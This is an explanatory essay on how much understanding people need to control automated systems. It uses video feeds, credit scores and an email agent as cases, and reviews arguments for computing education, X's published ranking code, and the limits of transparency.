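# Human control over automated systems that shape people's choices, and how much understanding it requires

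## Agency, control and three ways a system can shape a choice

An automated system is software that produces rankings, scores, decisions or actions without a person working out each one. Such systems pick the next video on a phone, estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and increasingly write and send messages on someone's behalf. People build and use these systems, but it is often hard to say who, if anyone, controls what they do. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners give different answers, and much of their disagreement is about how well someone has to understand a system to control it.

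### Agency, autonomy and control

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them for reasons. On the standard view in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is something a person does if it is intentional under at least one description. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you intended. People who use automated systems also do many things without intending or knowing it.

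Some philosophers think the standard view is too narrow, because people sometimes act spontaneously for no reason, or because simple organisms seem to act without beliefs or desires. Someone choosing a video or applying for a loan has agency on any of these views. Whether software has agency is less clear, and the industry's use of "agents" as a trade name for its products does not settle it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that an AI system could have causal control over its actions if the best explanation of what it does cites something like mental states rather than physical causes. The question of human control arises whether or not software has agency, since a manager can lose control of an employee, who clearly has agency.

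A person is autonomous when their aims and choices are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes this from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move them to act. Accounts of autonomy usually require competence (the ability to reason and to control oneself) and authenticity (desires the person can in some sense call their own). A person can also be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one part of life, as some addicted smokers do. So a system might leave someone's agency intact, in that they still choose for reasons, but cast doubt on their autonomy because it helped produce the desires behind the choice. Engineers use "autonomous" in a different sense, for a machine that acts without step-by-step direction,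 whoever's aims it serves.

Control is the hardest of the three to define. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom say what control is. The older definitions they collect come from particular fields: a commander's authority over subordinates, a manager's means of getting a strategy carried out, and an engineer's adjustment of an input to get a desired output. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be inevitable, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. Luck does not count either, so a lottery winner did not control the draw. Reliable success requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles.

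Chin and colleagues deliberately leave out control *over* anything. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. Similarly, someone could adjust every setting on a video app and still not have the evening they wanted, while someone with no influence on the ranking can put the phone away. Control over an automated system is narrower. It means being able to set what the system is to do, notice when it does something else, and correct it. This matters to most people because it is supposed to bring wider control, but they can have either kind without the other.

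### A feed, a score and an email agent

An automated system can shape a person's choices in at least three ways. It can arrange the options the person chooses from, make decisions about the person, or act on the person's behalf.

A video feed arranges options using a recommender system. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines this as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to show a user. TikTok has published an outline of how its "For You" feed works. The inputs include the videos a user has watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, their region and language, facts about each video such as its length and soundtrack, and the behaviour of other users with similar tastes. The software estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each video, combines these estimates into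 one score, and ranks the videos by score. It then replaces videos that are too similar to each other. Other rules also apply during the process, such as one that excludes anything posted by an account holder under 16.

The user sees one video after another, but not the scores or the videos that weren't chosen. TikTok (2022) introduced a panel called "Why this video", which lists reasons for a recommendation, such as the user's own past interactions. Users can also filter keywords, refresh the feed or mark a video "Not interested". But *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mobile app, notes that the "Not interested" button is in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it. The audit also notes that the feed starts by making inferences from signals such as watch time, whereas older social networks began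 by asking people whom they wanted to follow. Users still make the final choice, since nothing forces them to watch.

A loan applicant has no such last move. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *What is a credit score?* that a credit score is a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to pay back a loan on time. A formula calculates the score, usually between 300 and 850, from a person's record of paying bills, their current debts, the number, type and age of their accounts, how much of their available credit they use, their new applications for credit, and any foreclosure or bankruptcy. Companies use the score to decide whether to offer a mortgage or a credit card and at what interest rate, and also to screen tenants and price insurance. Each person has more than one score, because the result varies with the formula, the source of the data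 and even the day.

People can look up their own credit scores for free, and the CFPB lists the factors that usually count, though not their weights. Scores affect applicants' lives through the lender's decision to approve a loan, refuse it, or approve it at a higher rate. The score only predicts repayment, and the lender decides what score is high enough. But when a lender applies a fixed cut-off and considers nothing else, the formula has in effect made the decision.

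The third case comes from Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group who hands her professional correspondence to a software agent. Working from her instructions, the agent sorts incoming messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes the rest up to her. It handles dozens of items an hour. The replies, appointments and refusals go out under her name, and she sees only what the agent passes up unless she looks for the rest.

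The case is close to real ones. Google now describes Gmail as a "personal, proactive inbox assistant" in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warns that letting Anthropic's assistant Claude send mail without the user's approval could create problems. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) expects people to start using a new excuse, that their agent didn't flag a message for them. This excuse amounts to a claim about control, because the person accepts that the inbox is theirs but denies being responsible for the failure to respond.

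Real systems rarely keep to one of these roles. The research leader's agent also decides about the student whose meeting request it declines, and it arranges the leader's options, because she answers only what it shows her. A video feed also decides whether the people who make videos have an audience. The declined student never chose to use the agent and may not know it exists, but is still a "person affected", a useful term for anyone whose options, treatment or choices a system shapes, whether or not they use it.

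### Causing an outcome and controlling it

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a clear example of a human who is present and active but not in control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. Horowitz and Scharre call human control over the weapon "far from meaningful". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates to a United Nations meeting, likewise takes as a premise that pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt, without awareness of what one is doing, is not human control in any substantive sense.

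Horowitz and Scharre think a person can rely on a machine and decide quickly while still being in control. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. All the information about the target comes from sensors and computers, the decision may take seconds, and a computer guides the missile after launch. They still count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether to fire. The person with the light bulb makes no judgement that could have come out differently. The difference between the two may be smaller when the screen is wrong, because a pilot with no other view of the target has little with which to correct it. Horowitz and Scharre would have to reply by appealing to design, testing and training, since a pilot who knows where the equipment tends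 to fail has some grounds for holding fire.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can make a real causal contribution to an outcome and still lack control. This happens when they cannot influence the morally important parts of the process, have too little information or too few options, or fail to appreciate what the system can do. The paper compares such cases with behaviour under the influence of powerful drugs or a phobia. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may recognise every reason to go out and still stay indoors. The person's own mind causes this behaviour, but reasons make no difference to it. The paper takes this idea from a theory of moral responsibility based on the concept of guidance control.

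The same distinctions apply outside weapons. A loan officer who types a refusal whenever a score falls below the line is like someone who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up. So is the research leader if she approves forty drafts without reading them. The feed is a harder case. Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok documentation telling users that they curate the feed best if they "simply use and enjoy the app". Someone who lingers over a video of a car crash may therefore get more car crashes, and their own behaviour will have been a cause. Like the burglar, they did not intend that result, since they only meant to watch the video. But a user who knows that watch time counts can skip the crash on purpose, and the same swipe then becomes an attempt to steer the feed. In this example, knowing that one fact lets the user try to control the feed rather than merely affect it. Whether the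 attempt succeeds depends on how the feed responds.

### Whose control, and whose understanding

Four kinds of party might control an automated system. The first is the user or person affected, such as the viewer, the loan applicant or the student waiting for a reply. The second is the overseer, a person assigned to watch a running system and intervene when needed, such as a loan officer who can set a score aside. The third is the provider, which includes both the designer, who builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation or person that puts it to use under its own authority. TikTok fills both roles, but in lending they can be separate firms, one selling the formula and another relying on it. The research leader is user, deployer and overseer of her system, but she did not design it. The fourth is the public, which acts through legislatures, regulators and courts, and can set terms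 for all the others.

Several parties can have some control at the same time. In the ground attack that Horowitz and Scharre describe, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission and a soldier decides whether to shoot. One party can also be in control where another is not, which is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control and at what level. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons, but those may be the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators rather than those of the person operating it. They add that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. For example, a lender might fully control its scoring system without that control benefiting the applicants it refuses.

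The accounts disagree about whether control requires understanding, and if so, how much and whose. The person with the light bulb shows that some awareness is necessary, at least for whoever is supposed to be making the decision. Horowitz and Scharre hold that operators need enough information to judge whether their own action is lawful, but that no single operator needs the complete picture. In Baum and colleagues' version of the tradition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven founded, at least one human in the chain of design or operation must understand what the system can do. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on feeds and authenticity, holds that recommenders would best allow users to be themselves if users could both control them and have them explained. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* focuses on citizens, and calls knowledge of how the technology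 works a "vital first step" toward a public capable of governing it. A feed could pass Baum and colleagues' test but fail the one Brookings proposes if its engineers understand it well and its billion viewers hardly understand it at all.

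## The argument that people must understand the code that governs them

The idea that citizens must know how computing works before they can govern it is much older than video feeds. In the spring of 1961, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked its centenary with eight lectures on management and the computer of the future. Two of the speakers, the novelist C. P. Snow and the computer scientist Alan Perlis, argued for teaching computing to people well beyond the specialists. Snow feared the power of the few who already understood computing, while Perlis thought learning it would help students think. Later writers combined Snow's fear with Perlis's proposal into the most demanding account of human control over automated systems, which holds that people have control only if they understand the code and data behind those systems.

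### From Snow's warning to *Program or Be Programmed*

Snow had been a physicist and had organised the work of scientists for the British government during the Second World War. At MIT he warned that "a handful of people", with no relation to the will of society, would secretly make decisions that affect everyone's lives. Mark Guzdial, who studies computing education, quotes the warning in *Getting Everyone the IT Education They Need* (2021) and reads it as a case for teaching everyone about computing, so that they understand its dangers. Snow had said something similar about advanced societies in general at Harvard the year before. In the recording of the *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, he adds that the men who formally make the great choices do not fully understand them. Time magazine reported that the remedy he proposed there was to have more scientists in government,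 which is much narrower than educating everyone.

Perlis, who directed the computation centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, proposed that science and engineering students start programming in their first year and liberal arts students in their second. He was already trying this with 46 students, and another 200 were starting that spring. Each had to solve about 20 problems by computer in a term, which produced so many programs that Perlis had the computer grade them. Guzdial explains in *Computer Science Was Invented to Teach Everyone About Everything* that Perlis thought programming gave students a new way to see the world and solve problems in their own subjects. These reasons had little to do with politics. Perlis's later *In Praise of APL* lists his main reasons for teaching computer science to all university students. Most concern skills, such as composing algorithms, but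 the list also includes the consequences of computer scientists' work for the outside world.

In a lecture for Danish radio, in print by 1967, the computer scientist Peter Naur compared computing with languages and mathematics, which pupils learn partly because so many other subjects depend on them. He expected computers to stop seeming mysterious once computing was well established in general education. He called this a necessary condition for human supremacy over computers, and for making their use an ordinary democratic matter instead of one left to a small group of experts.

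The American writer Ted Nelson published *Computer Lib* himself in 1974 for the general public, on the premise that "everybody should understand computers". He complained of a "computer priesthood" that gave outsiders answers they could not follow, and noted that even members of Congress could not get information they wanted out of computers. But Nelson asked for little knowledge. He thought computers were as easy to understand as cameras, and said his book would help readers tell "apples from oranges", not make them programmers. He wanted people who were angry at "the computer" to complain instead to whoever had designed the bad system, politely at first and later perhaps with sit-ins.

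The slogan "code is law" comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, who developed the idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Lessig identified four regulators of behaviour, namely law, social norms, markets and architecture (how the physical or technical world is built). On the internet, the architecture is code. A website that requires a password regulates who may enter more strictly than most statutes could, because a person can break a statute and face the penalty later but cannot get past the login page without the password. Lessig concluded that the public should have a say in which values go into code, because somebody will choose them in any case. He also favoured open code, which outsiders can inspect, as a check on hidden regulation.

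The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff presented the argument to individual readers as an ultimatum in his book *Program or Be Programmed* (2010). Vee's *Understanding Computer Programming as a Literacy* quotes his promise that people who learn to program gain "access to the control panel of civilization", alongside similar claims by computer scientists and enthusiasts, who have compared programming to reading and writing in the half century since Perlis's lecture.

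### The argument in premises

These writers were mostly trying to rouse an audience, and they left some steps out. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Code and data fix much of what people can see and do.
2. People who alone understand those rules hold power over everyone else.
3. Only someone who understands a rule can direct it or contest it.
4. Schools and other public education can teach enough of this understanding.

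The strong conclusion is that every person must understand the code that governs them, while the weak one is only that understanding must spread widely enough that no small group monopolises it. The strong conclusion requires the further assumption that nobody can direct or contest a rule on someone else's behalf. Otherwise, a loan applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring could rely on a journalist, consumer group or regulator who does.

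Nelson, and Rushkoff in 2010, come closest to the strong conclusion. Nelson asks only that readers can tell one kind of system from another, while Rushkoff offers control to people who program. Naur is harder to place. He wanted every pupil to study computing, but the danger he described was rule by a few experts, and a society could avoid that even if many pupils forgot their lessons. Snow's warning also supports only the weak conclusion, though Guzdial uses it to argue for universal teaching. Lessig's argument needs only the weak conclusion because it relies on the public acting collectively. Perlis wanted universal teaching but did not base his case on control.

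### Whether the premises hold

Code does limit what people can do, often in ways they don't notice. Kodu, a Microsoft tool with which children build games, is a small example. One version listed shooting among the few actions on its top menu, put speech in a sub-menu, and had no option for friendship between characters. Outside researchers then worked with Microsoft's team on a version that put friendship on the same level as shooting. Children made a wider variety of games with it, but the researchers had also changed the lessons and the sample games, so the menu may not be the only cause.

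Someone who reads Kodu's code can find the menu in it. Systems trained on data are harder to fit into the argument, because they contain few rules that anyone wrote. This is one source of opacity, which means that the people dealing with a system cannot know how it works or the grounds for what it does. Rushkoff (2022) accepts much of this point in *Program or Be Programmed*, an essay looking back on the book. He writes that developers give such a system a goal and a lot of data, and it tries everything and keeps what works, using techniques that no one understands. His example is a social media feed that shows people pictures of their former partners having fun. Nobody wrote a rule telling the feed to do this, but the pictures increased engagement, which was the developers' goal.

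Rushkoff concludes that the original goals matter even more. This preserves the premise but changes what people need to understand. Someone with access to TikTok's whole program could read the rule that excludes posts by account holders under 16, and the formula that turns estimates of a viewer's behaviour into a ranking. But they would not learn from the program why it predicts that a particular viewer will finish a particular video. For systems like this, knowing the goal and the data may be more useful than being able to read code.

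One objection to the premise about power is that people safely depend on experts all the time. Patients take drugs without knowing any pharmacology, and hardly anyone checks an engineer's calculations before crossing a bridge. Nelson was unimpressed by this comparison because he thought doctors, lawyers and construction engineers hoarded knowledge too. He welcomed the women's health books of the early 1970s, whose message to doctors was that they no longer owned people's bodies.

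A better reply is that relying on doctors is fairly safe because doctors need a licence, patients can get a second opinion or sue, and other doctors can often tell when a treatment was wrong. These safeguards all require people who understand medicine and don't work for the doctor. The comparison is therefore evidence against the strong conclusion and for the weak one. An applicant need not understand credit scoring if enough independent people do and can examine the lender's formula and act on what they find.

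The same premise also implies that understanding and power always go together. Snow's Harvard lecture describes men who had the authority to make a choice but did not fully understand it. In software firms, people often understand a system but lack the authority to change it. A programmer at a lender, for example, may know exactly how the cut-off works but have no authority to move it. Vee writes that programmers and designers "still call the shots", but adds in brackets that it may be the companies they work for.

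People can sometimes contest a decision without understanding the rule behind it. An applicant who finds someone else's unpaid debt in her credit record can show that her score is wrong whatever the formula. But to argue that the formula gives too much weight to new credit applications, she has to know that it counts them and roughly how heavily. So the premise is too strong as a claim about contesting individual decisions, but more plausible as a claim about contesting rules.

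Understanding a system changes nothing for people who have no power to act on what they know. A worker could explain precisely what was wrong with a new computer system and still have to use it. The Swedish labour movement seems to have seen this early. *Popular education and the digital citizen* (Rahm and Fejes, 2017) describes how Sweden responded to computers in the 1970s with mass adult education. A 1975 textbook, *Computers on our terms*, told readers that only wider knowledge could give non-experts more influence. In 1978 the trade union confederation and a distance-learning company produced a course that reached 100,000 people. Its material also called for unions to have the right to approve new computer systems at certain workplaces, test them before permanent introduction, keep the pace slow enough to monitor the effects, and return to the old way of working if the results were bad.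 Unions and researchers also jointly proposed letting unions veto any use of computers until they had worked out their own policy.

The demand for understanding can also shift blame from a computer system to the people who don't understand it. Rahm and Fejes find that Swedish policy changed in this direction. In the 1970s officials wanted the whole population to learn enough to criticise computerisation and influence it. In the early 1980s they began to describe computers as inevitable, and education as a way of keeping up. Recent policy aims to teach the use of digital services to people supposedly at risk of exclusion, such as the elderly, immigrants, the disabled and the homeless. Rahm and Fejes worked from policy papers, textbooks and broadcasts, so their evidence concerns how officials and educators framed the problem rather than what the students learned.

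A lender could likewise blame borrowers by answering every complaint about its formula with advice to read up on credit scores. But the argument doesn't require blaming individuals. Naur put the duty on the education system, and Nelson told the public to complain to the designers. The argument becomes a problem when an institution treats the individual's lack of knowledge as the only thing to fix, because then nobody has to change the system.

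### What schools did with the argument

The remaining premise, that schools can teach enough, is the easiest to examine because several countries have tried. Brown, Caspersen and Kölling (2025), in *Informatics in Schools*, compare Denmark with England. They use "informatics" to mean computing as a school subject. They know both systems first-hand, and Caspersen co-chaired the group that developed the Danish curriculum for younger pupils.

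Denmark stayed close to Naur's idea. A task force set up in 2008 recommended a general computing subject for upper secondary schools, which Denmark developed and made permanent in 2015, but not compulsory. Between 2018 and 2021, about 5 per cent of primary and lower secondary schools tried out a version for younger pupils. In one of its four parts, "digital empowerment", pupils examine the values and intentions built into technology and how it shapes people's lives. They analyse a digital product roughly as a literature class analyses a novel, and consider how the designers could have made it differently. The other parts cover design, computational modelling, and technical knowledge including programming.

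The official evaluation of the trial reported that pupils of all genders were motivated and learned successfully, and that teachers urgently needed formal training. The government that received this positive report did not follow it up. In Denmark, computing was still widespread only in upper secondary schools when Brown and colleagues wrote in 2025.

England moved faster and had a narrower aim. In 2014 computing replaced an unpopular subject about using office software and other applications, and the national curriculum now includes it from age 5 to 14. The English computing curriculum fits on two pages, while the Danish proposal runs to more than 50. England's concentrates on programming, with a substantial part on using technology, and says much less about ethics and social consequences. Brown and colleagues report that an economic argument first caught politicians' attention. Some of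 the loudest support came from industry, including Google's Eric Schmidt, and critics suspected that companies wanted schools to train their future staff. The government initially provided no money to train teachers, so voluntary organisations had to step in.

Sweden decided in 2017 to put programming into its compulsory schools. *The future scribe* (2023), an analysis of Swedish policy documents and curricula, finds a gap between the policy's purpose and the curricula. The national digital strategy aims for all children to understand how programming steers the information that reaches them, which is close to what Naur hoped for. But the curricula treat programming as specialised knowledge within mathematics and technology, not as part of the humanities and social sciences. A Swedish pupil could therefore learn to write a program without ever discussing in a civics lesson how programs affect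 public debate.

Researchers have mostly measured whether pupils enjoy computing, learn it and choose it later, so little is known about whether teaching it gives people more control over automated systems. The findings on pupils' later choices have been disappointing. English reformers hoped that compulsory computing from age 5 would bring more girls into the optional courses from age 14, but early research suggests that the new subject is less balanced between boys and girls than the one it replaced. Guzdial reports that more high schools in the United States now offer computing, but the number and diversity of students who take it have not risen as much.

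Some evidence on adults is more direct. Rahm and Fejes quote a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that people with better information-processing skills are more likely to believe they can affect the political process. This is only a correlation, and people can believe they have influence without having any. Sweden is a discouraging case. It topped the OECD's ranking for problem-solving with digital tools, yet Rahm and Fejes see less debate there about computers and power than in the 1970s, even though software alone now handles more than half of the requests to the Swedish Social Insurance Agency. One country's history can't show what would have happened with less education, but it suggests that a population can become very good at using computers without becoming more inclined to question them.

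Research on learning supports the same conclusion. Brown and colleagues review the popular claim that programming teaches a general way of thinking that pupils will apply elsewhere, and conclude that such transfer is limited and usually comes late. People once made similar claims for Latin, chess and music, without consistent evidence. The limited transfer weakens Perlis's original case for programming as a training of the mind. It also matters for the civic argument, because a pupil who can sort a list in Python won't automatically see what is wrong with a benefits formula. If schools want pupils to judge such formulas, they probably have to teach that directly.

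Brown and colleagues argue that every pupil should be taught computing because citizens need to understand the power and limits of digital technology to live in a society based on it. They note that most pupils will never be software engineers, and they think programming is a good way to make abstract ideas concrete but should not be the point of the subject. They also admit that this civic argument often persuades governments less than the promise of well-paid jobs.

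They take "every pupil" literally, which reveals a problem with the strong conclusion. About 18 per cent of pupils in England have special educational needs, and many of the block-based programming tools common in schools don't work for blind pupils. If controlling a system required understanding its code, people the lessons don't work for would have no control over the systems that affect them. Some of them will depend more than most people on benefits and health services, and therefore on automated decisions. The weak conclusion doesn't have this consequence, because other people can contest a rule for them.

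### Code that no person has read

In 1961, Peter Elias, an electrical engineer responding to Perlis's lecture, objected that students would soon address computers in language so natural that there would be little programming left to teach. His prediction now looks far-sighted. Half a century later, Vee disagreed with it, pointing out that even the most readable programming languages still required exact and explicit instructions, and that simple tools for non-programmers left the important choices to the people who built the tools.

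The first part of that reply is now out of date, because AI systems write much of the code that people run, often from a request in ordinary language. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by describing what one wants, accepting whatever the AI system writes and no longer reading the changes. Many more people can make software this way, and some of it goes into use without anyone having read it.

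This weakens the jobs argument more than the civic one. Brown and colleagues wrote as recently as 2025 that programmers' jobs were well paid and had long-term growth potential, and governments found this argument persuasive. It gets weaker if companies need fewer people to write code. The civic argument still holds because it never depended on pupils becoming programmers, but it may now have to persuade governments without much help from the economic one. England's plans already point toward a broader subject. *Spring 2026 PCAS Update*, a post by the director of a university programme in computing for the arts and sciences, quotes a plan to replace the computer science GCSE, an exam pupils usually take at 16. The new qualification would reflect the whole computing curriculum and keep programming and algorithms among its core principles. The director welcomes the change as a return to the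 original idea of computer science as a broad subject for everyone.

Unread code is a harder problem for the premise about power. Nelson could attack a priesthood because he assumed that its members knew what their machines were doing. If nobody has read a program, there may be no group that alone understands it. Whether or not they understand the program, the people who asked for it, judged it good enough and put it to use still have power over everyone it affects. A legal duty to test the program and publish the results might reduce that power, but teaching the public to read code would not do so by itself.

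People can also find out what a program does by testing it, without reading its code. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to write its scoring software and no employee reads the code. An auditor could invent pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode, submit them and compare the scores. This requires little programming, but the auditor needs access to the software and a good idea of which comparisons matter. Testing also finds only what someone thought to look for. Thousands of tests might miss a line of code that lowers the score of everyone who applied in one particular week, even though the line might be obvious to a competent reader.

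The same AI systems can explain a program to someone who has never written one, which makes some understanding much easier to get than it was when Nelson wrote. A loan applicant could paste in a page of code, if the lender published it, and ask what it does with her income. Unless she could read the code herself, she would need someone else to check the explanation. Few people will do that checking, so AI-written code makes the strong conclusion even less realistic. It also makes the weak one more urgent. When people wrote all the code, the weak conclusion's minimum was normally met without anyone arranging it, because at least the author of a program had understood it at some point. Now a deployer has to arrange for someone to understand it, and the people affected need someone outside the deployer's control who can understand it too.

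## What kind of understanding could give control

Understanding an automated system can mean at least five things. For a lender's scoring system, they are:

1. Reading the code, such as the line that refuses every applicant below a cut-off.
2. Knowing how a trained model computes its output, so that one can say why these inputs produced this score.
3. Predicting the system's behaviour from use, as a broker might after sending the lender hundreds of applications.
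4. Knowing the system's goal and data, for instance that it predicts missed payments from ten years of past loans.
5. Knowing the justification for its rules, meaning why the lender thinks it right to count a particular fact against an applicant.

People can have any of these kinds of understanding without the others. The broker may never have seen the code, and the programmer who wrote the cut-off may not know why the managers chose it.

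### Drivers and passengers

A driver who brakes well may know nothing about mechanics. She knows how hard to press the pedal and how far the car will travel before it stops, and she learned both by driving. That is enough because the brake responds in much the same way every time and she feels the result within a second. It also helps that people who understand brakes designed and inspected hers.

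The driver's experience misleads her the first time she drives on ice. Someone who knew why tyres grip could work out in advance what would happen, but she may have to skid to find out. Predicting from experience therefore gives people control only in conditions like those they have already met. Similarly, after a month the research leader may be able to guess which requests her email agent will decline, but an unusual message could surprise her. The provider could also replace the underlying model overnight, which is a risk the driver does not normally face with her brakes.

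Control takes some knowledge of which action produces which result, and also the power to take the action. An engineer who designed the car's engine understands the car far better than the driver does, but she can't steer it from the passenger seat. She can warn the driver of a fault, but only the driver can act on the warning. Most people affected by automated systems also lack that power, including the student whose meeting request the agent declined.

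### What X published and what it kept back

X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of what outsiders gain from reading code. It released much of its ranking software in 2023, updated the release in 2025, and published a new version in January 2026. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook still kept their ranking systems proprietary then, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), a report from the marketing news site PPC Land.

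Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined X's 2025 code release, which has roughly 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code that produced it. Their tracing stopped at 13 "dead-ends", where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish.

Some rules are fully visible, such as the one that drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring. Others are visible except for the numbers. The code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but that is only a default, and X can use a different value in production. The ranking itself depends on a trained model that X left out. As on TikTok, the program combines estimates of how a viewer will respond to each post, here the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement:

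score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is a probability and each w is the weight X gives to that kind of engagement. In the published code, every weight is 0.0, so a reader learns that X predicts replies but not whether it values a reply more than a like. X withheld the real weights, which are the closest thing the feed has to a written goal. Outsiders knew more in 2023, when a file in a companion release listed a weight for replies 27 times the weight for likes.

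The paid blue checkmark shows how a trained model can replace a readable rule. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with the checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Anyone who could read the file could find this rule and object to it. In the 2025 release those multipliers no longer run. Instead, the model receives the author's checkmark status as an input and may raise or lower the post's score by an amount that can't be determined from the code.

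Reading code can also mislead. The 2025 release still contains older code that the current feed never uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who found those filters without checking whether they were still in use could accuse X of a practice it had abandoned. Outsiders cannot confirm that the published program is the one X runs.

People can learn even less from reading the code of the January 2026 version. PPC Land reports that X removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, relying instead on a model that learns what is relevant from each user's history. The release did not include the weights, the trained model or the training data. In May 2026, an update described in xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) added a small trained model and a script that runs it. People outside the company can now experiment with a working ranker, although this "mini"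 model may not rank posts the way the full-size one does.

By reading code, outsiders can check written rules and some of a company's claims about them. For example, X's AI model Grok can label posts as politically left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the 2025 release that contradicts this. They also found that the system can log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, but found no indication of what X does with the logs. A regulator could ask X about this, which nobody would have known to do without reading the code.

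With the full trained model, outsiders could run and test it, for example by changing only the checkmark and comparing the scores. They still might not know how it arrives at those scores. Testing helps least with predicting how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried and with repairing a fault at its cause, so knowing how the model works would be most useful there.

### Goals, data and reasons

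People can discuss a goal without being able to program. If X published its weights, a parliamentary committee could debate whether a feed should reward replies more than likes. Whoever sets the goal also steers everything the system later learns to do. But this control is coarse. People can't tell from the goal why one person saw one post, and a model can reach the goal in a way nobody intended, as in Rushkoff's example of the feed that shows people their former partners. Knowing the data helps with a different problem, judging how far to trust a prediction. If a lender's records contain hardly any self-employed borrowers, its predictions about them deserve less trust, whatever formula it uses.

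People who know the justification for a rule can argue that the rule should not exist. *Against the Power of Algorithms* (Krajewski, 2019) describes a man in rural Finland who tried to buy building materials online on credit in 2015. The credit company, Svea, refused him because of a score and would not explain how it had calculated the score. He took the company to court, and the case reached Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

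The score turned out to be based on his place of residence, gender, mother tongue and age, not on his own finances. Svea had given points according to how many people in each group had bad credit records. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The tribunal ruled that Svea had treated him as a statistical profile instead of an individual, and Svea announced that it would stop using mother tongue.

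Krajewski concludes that more people should learn to read source code and add critical comments to it, much as Roman jurists commented on cases. The Finnish case seems to support a different conclusion. The program worked as its designers intended, so someone searching the code for a fault would have found none. The applicant needed the list of criteria, Svea's reason for using them, and a tribunal with the power to reject that reason.

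Trained models often make such reasons hard to find. Grok can also label posts on X as "spam", "slop" or "low quality", but the 2025 code does not define these terms. An author whose posts received such a label could not argue that the definition was unfair, because none has been published. In other systems, the only reason for counting a fact against someone may be that it helped to predict outcomes in the training data. Svea had such a reason, but the tribunal did not think it was good enough.

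### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how systems classify and rank them. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Even with access to the code, many people lack the technical skill to read it. Machine learning is also opaque in itself because of how the algorithms work and the scale at which organisations use them. A trained model may combine many small numerical influences, and no step in the calculation has to correspond to a reason a person would give.

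All three problems apply to X. It keeps its weights secret, most of its users can't read its code, and even an expert with access to the trained model would find it hard to interpret. Each problem needs a different remedy. A law can require a company to disclose its weights. Education, or an expert working for the public, can help people understand the code. Neither would explain what a large model has learned, which requires research that is still incomplete.

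Secrecy sometimes has a good reason. Bekavac and Mayer accept that if X published all of its safety thresholds, organised groups could adjust their posts to stay just below them. But outsiders cannot tell from the release which omissions were made for that reason. The law can also protect secrecy. *The heteronomy of algorithms*, a chapter arguing that people must know digital systems "from the inside", points out that opening up some commercial software is a crime.

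Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. The same ranking program can be clear to an engineer at X, partly clear to an auditor and opaque to a user. A company can therefore call a system transparent because it has published the code, even if the people affected learn nothing from that code.

### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether looking inside a system produces insight, whether insight produces knowledge, and whether knowledge lets people hold the system to account. Many demands for transparency rely on this chain of reasoning, and the paper lists ten ways it can go wrong.

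Several limits of transparency concern power. Exposure works by shaming people or forcing them to act, so it achieves little against an organisation that can ignore the shame. Data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, carried on despite repeated calls for openness. An organisation can also use disclosure to hide information, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, read and judge the information, and they may have neither the time nor anyone to discuss it with.

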